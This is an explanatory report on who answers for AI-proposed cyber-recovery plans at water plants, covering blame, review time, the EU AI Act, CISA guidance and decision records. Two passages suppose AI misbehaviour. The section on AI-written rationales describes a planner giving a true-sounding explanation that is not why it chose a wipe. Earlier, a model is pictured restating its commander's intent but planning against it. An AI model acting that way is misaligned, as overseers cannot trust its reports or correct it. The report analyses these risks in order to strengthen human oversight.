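Someone who knows the plant should therefore classify actions by their physical effects, set a time limit for reversing each one, and cap how many an agent can take before a person reviews them together. The classification will still depend on the state of the plant. Isolating a pumping station may be harmless at night but serious when demand peaks in the morning.

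Commander's intent is a military term for a short statement of what an operation has to achieve and why. It lets subordinates adapt when their orders no longer fit the situation. At the water company, it might read: "Keep the water safe and maintain supply to the hospital. Stop the malware from spreading, but don't stop treatment to do it." If the operations chief finds that the planned isolation would also shut down the hospital's pumping station, they could contain the malware another way without waiting for the next action plan.

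A planner needs some way to turn that statement into choices. Hammar and colleagues' planner minimises only recovery time, so it can't weigh an hour of recovery against the hospital's water pressure. A language model could be given the commander's statement in its instructions and repeat it accurately, but its plan might still not follow the statement.

A tabletop exercise could test this by giving the planner a scenario in which the fastest recovery cuts off the hospital. The organisers could see whether the planner chooses a slower plan, warns that it can't meet the commander's intent, or proposes the fastest plan anyway. They could also record whether anyone in the command team notices.

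## Who answers for an approved plan: rules, guidance and incident reports

When an approved plan goes wrong, investigators often begin with the name on the approval. That name answers only one of three questions:

- Authority: who had the right to approve the plan?
- Detection: who could have found the mistake with the information and time they had?
- Blame: whom do managers, courts and the public hold responsible?

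One person may have the authority to approve a plan, another may be able to see what is wrong with it, and a third may be punished for it. Suppose a water company's incident commander approves a plan that restarts a pump while its outlet valve is shut. The commander had the authority, but only a technician standing beside the pump could see the valve. Afterwards, the company may dismiss the analyst who passed on the planner's proposal.

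### Why blame falls on the nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Each accident Elish discusses involved a person working alongside an automated system, though none involved an AI recovery planner.

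| Accident | What the operator could know or do | Who took most of the early public blame |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 1979 | Knew something was wrong, but no display showed a key water level directly | Control-room operators |
| Therac-25 radiation machine, mid-1980s | Could not tell that the machine had given an overdose, except from patients' reports of pain | Manufacturer |
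| Air France Flight 447, 2009 | Had enough information to react, but automation may have left the pilots too little practice | Pilots |
| Uber self-driving test car, 2018 | Could brake, but first had to notice that the software had not recognised a pedestrian | Safety driver |

In the Air France case, the aircraft's speed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. US news coverage still focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under US rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover fails, only the pilot is left to blame. The supplier of a recovery planner could similarly specify a two-minute approval window and treat any later accident as the operator's mistake.

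Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often people blame the wrong person. The article is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Elish's own counterexample is Therac-25, where months of inquiries had already traced the overdoses to the manufacturer's software by the time they became public. Elish expects misplaced blame mostly right after a highly publicised accident, and a failed recovery that cut off a town's water would probably be widely publicised.

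There is still a good case for naming an approver. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way. A named approver also has a reason to be careful. Someone who alone must answer for wiping a server is more likely to open the backup beforehand than someone who shares the approval with four others.

Naming someone to approve a plan can lead to careful review only if that person can act on their doubts. They need evidence they can understand, time to examine it and the power to refuse. Without these, naming an approver mostly helps investigators know whom to contact.

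### Two minutes for a 20-step plan

If the planner sends an operator a 20-step recovery plan and allows two minutes for a decision, the operator has six seconds per step. Participants in Rajhans's experiment took 17 to 21 seconds to classify a single simulated alert, which is probably easier than judging a recovery action. At 20 seconds per step, the operator could check six of the 20 steps.

If each step in a 20-step plan has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the plan has about a 33% chance of containing at least one mistake. An operator who checks six of the steps and catches 80% of the mistakes in them reduces the chance that a mistake gets through to about 26%. The operator's approval adds some protection, but much less than a manager might assume from seeing it in the ticket.

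If two of the steps wipe servers and the rest are easy to undo, the operator can make better use of the two minutes by spending one on each wipe. A minute is long enough to read the result of a backup test, but not to run one. It therefore seems fair to hold the operator responsible for some mistakes in the plan but not others. The table shows what seems fair, which may differ from the law.

| Mistake in the plan | Who could have detected it | Who should mainly answer for it |
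|---|---|---|
| Wipes a server although the screen shows that its backup failed | The operator | The operator |
| Treats a controller as clean because it keeps no logs | Engineers who know which devices keep logs | Managers who let the planner assess that controller |
| Closes valves in an order that damages a pump | A process engineer | Whoever sent the plan for approval without consulting one |
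| Confuses two models of controller, a fault the supplier knew about | The supplier | The supplier, if it did not warn its customers |

The deadline needs its own explanation. If the attacker is two minutes from the chemical dosing controls, approving a plan after a partial check may be the best available choice, even if it turns out badly. If the two minutes are only a software setting, whoever chose it should be able to explain why. If the plan runs automatically when the time runs out, the operator only had a chance to veto it, and recording the result as an approval would be misleading.

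### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

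Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a water company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Neither article sets a minimum review time. The operator with two minutes may have the authority to reject the plan, but six seconds per step would be hard to defend as the necessary support. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so one approver can be enough for a plant. The two articles deal with authority and detection before an accident. They do not settle who pays compensation or faces discipline afterward, and they leave most of the question of blame to other laws and to employers.

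### Whether a recovery planner is high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. One category, in Annex III of the Act, covers critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft guidelines from the European Commission, gives three conditions that a system must meet to fall into this category:

- The provider intends it as a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
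- Its purpose is to help run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply.
- The organisation using it is one that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a planner that only isolates and rebuilds office computers would fall outside the category, even at a water company. Because of the word "solely", the exclusion is much less useful for a planner that also recommends when to stop a pump or restart water treatment, since those steps control a physical process.

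The draft examples on the European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* don't settle such cases, because a recovery planner could resemble any of three systems they describe. The examples place a cybersecurity tool outside the rules if it monitors a power grid's network traffic and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. They classify anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures. A system that warns the control room of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it "only enriches the decision-making options" of the operator.

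The table applies the draft to four uses of a planner. The classifications are interpretations, since the Commission's examples do not mention recovery planners.

| Intended use | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild office computers at a water company | Not high-risk | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Warn the control room and suggest precautions | Probably not high-risk | Other safeguards protect the plant |
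| Recommend when to shut down or restart water treatment | Probably high-risk | Supports decisions that directly affect physical safety |
| Recommend the same for a chemical factory | Outside this category | Chemical production is not on the list |

The chemical factory's planner could still be high-risk under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

Adding a human approver does not exempt a system from the high-risk classification, because the draft treats human oversight as something a high-risk system needs, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *EU AI Act*. Splitting a planner into several parts does not exempt it either, because the draft assesses linked AI agents as a whole. The planner by Gao and colleagues, which uses one program to order the machines and another to write the commands, would probably count as one system.

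The Act exempts AI that only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not extend this exemption to a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case, as a recovery planner does. A tool that only found the relevant pages of the plant's manual might qualify.

Responsibility depends largely on what the provider says the planner is for. A provider could sell a planner for cybersecurity only, and a customer could then use it to decide when to shut down a plant. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A water company could do this without realising it if control room staff gradually started asking the planner for advice about pumps.

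All of this may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. They also describe their examples as not exhaustive and open to revision.

The rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed them, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

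Planners already in use may be exempt for longer. McCann FitzGerald explains that an Annex III system in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installed a planner in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same planner installed a month later. The exemption might not last, because suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, and a court might consider that a significant change.

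### What official guidance asks of plants

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and other partners published joint guidance on AI in OT. The guidance is voluntary, but it already applies to the kind of decision a plant has to make. It states that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", which here means protecting people and property from physical harm. Under this statement, people can't blame the software, but it doesn't specify which person is responsible.

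CISA's guidance also advises plant owners to define the roles of everyone who develops, runs or uses an AI system, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. It says contracts should require suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off. If a supplier knew that its planner confused two controllers and didn't disclose it, such a contract would make it harder to put all the blame on the operator.

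For systems that only recommend actions, CISA suggests passing the recommendations through the plant's existing change management, the procedure for reviewing alterations to equipment. This would bring in engineers who understand the process. But a procedure that normally takes weeks is too slow during an attack, so a plant would need to prepare and practise a faster version for emergencies. The guidance also calls for written procedures for working without the AI, and for performance limits below which the plant goes back to other controls.

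Plants should log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. This matters for blame because, if the AI planner runs commands under an engineer's account, it will look from the records as if the engineer typed them.

The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, cover which systems EU law treats as high-risk. They do not replace the earlier advice from CISA and its partners on how a plant should run AI systems. A planner outside the high-risk category could still be a poor choice for safety decisions.

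### What incident reports leave out

Many reporting rules focus on the attack rather than the reasons for a decision. Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, reviewed the main OT standards and found that they call for incident reports without detailing what to record during an incident. One of the more specific standards, CIP-008-6, applies to the North American electricity industry and requires companies to notify the authorities within one hour. The notice covers the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got. A company could describe all three accurately without mentioning that an AI system had proposed the response.

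Vidal and colleagues propose a form with 25 entries, including a timeline, the affected equipment, the evidence collected, the expected effect on safety and the actions taken. It names an incident coordinator and separates actions on the physical process from actions on the network. The form would help investigators reconstruct what people did, but it has no entry for why someone approved an action or which alternatives they rejected.

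The researchers tested the form by filling it in for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders opened 30 circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. Missing and uncorrelated logs had delayed diagnosis of the attack. The test, done years later, shows that the form's entries fit a real case, but not that control room staff could fill them in during the outage.

The AI Act's logging duty has a similar gap. Automatic logs can record when a planner made a proposal and when an operator clicked "approve", but not what the operator was thinking.

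A post-incident report on an AI-assisted recovery needs to record what the AI proposed, who approved it, what happened and who answered for the result. In the Mercedes-Benz.io outage that Aires describes, a reader would want to know who accepted the agent's mistaken diagnosis, whether that person could have found the link between the two services themselves, and who decided what information the agent received. Reports on successful recoveries need the same details, because a plan can work even if nobody checked it.

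### A useful decision record

A record made at the time of the decision can preserve these details. The example below covers one step of a recovery at the water company, in which the planner proposes wiping a server that stores old pump readings.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Plan version 5, step 3: wipe the server |
| Evidence shown | Malware alert from 13:52, and a report that last night's backup finished |
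| Evidence missing | No test of whether the backup opens |
| Time available | Request at 14:10, reply due by 14:30, two other requests waiting |
| People consulted | Process engineer, by telephone |
| Changes made | Added a test of the backup before the wipe |
| Decision | Approved at 14:26 by the operations chief, for this step only |
| Reason | Backup opened on a spare machine, and the server controls no equipment |
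| Remaining doubt | The attacker may have altered readings before the backup |

The entry for evidence shown should contain what was on the screen at the time, not what the database held the next day. Otherwise, investigators may blame the operator for ignoring a log that arrived ten minutes after the decision. The entry for time available shows when a deadline was impossible, and the entry for changes shows whether the operator improved the plan or only accepted it. The last entry keeps a doubt visible to the next shift, unlike the reports in which university analysts deleted the companion's uncertainty.

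Keeping such a record takes time. If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, explaining every step of a 20-step plan takes ten minutes. Software can fill in the proposal, evidence and times automatically, and the team could require written reasons only for steps that are hard to undo. In a rush, the operator could speak the reason over a recorded line. A reason added the next day can still be useful, but it needs its own date and time, because people who know how a decision turned out may remember it as more careful or more reckless than it was.

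Operators also have to be able to fill in the record honestly without being punished for it. If managers use every admitted doubt against the person who wrote it, operators will soon stop admitting doubts.

### What an AI-written rationale proves

Many AI systems can write a reason for each recommendation. If the system stores that text unchanged and logs when it appeared, the record is good evidence of what the operator had a chance to read, but not necessarily of why the operator approved the recommendation. The text may also contain claims that an investigator can check, such as the time of a login.

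An AI tool's explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the recommendation. For example, Hammar and colleagues' planner might choose to wipe a server because it wrongly predicted that the evidence would survive. Its explanation might be that wiping the server removes the malware, which is true but isn't why it chose the wipe. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology (OT).

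The text also doesn't prove that the operator read, understood or agreed with it. The problem is worse if the software also drafts the operator's part of the record. If every ticket includes a sentence such as "approved after careful review of the evidence" by default, that sentence doesn't show that the operator reviewed the evidence.

An AI-written rationale can also shift blame unfairly onto the operator. Suppose the planner writes a page on each of the 20 steps and mentions on the ninth page that the backup is untested. The supplier could later argue that the operator had been warned, although nobody could have read 20 pages in two minutes. Investigators should therefore check both whether there was a warning and how prominent it was.

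The operator's own words are better evidence, even if they are few. For example, someone can check "Opened the backup at 14:21, files readable" against the server's logs.
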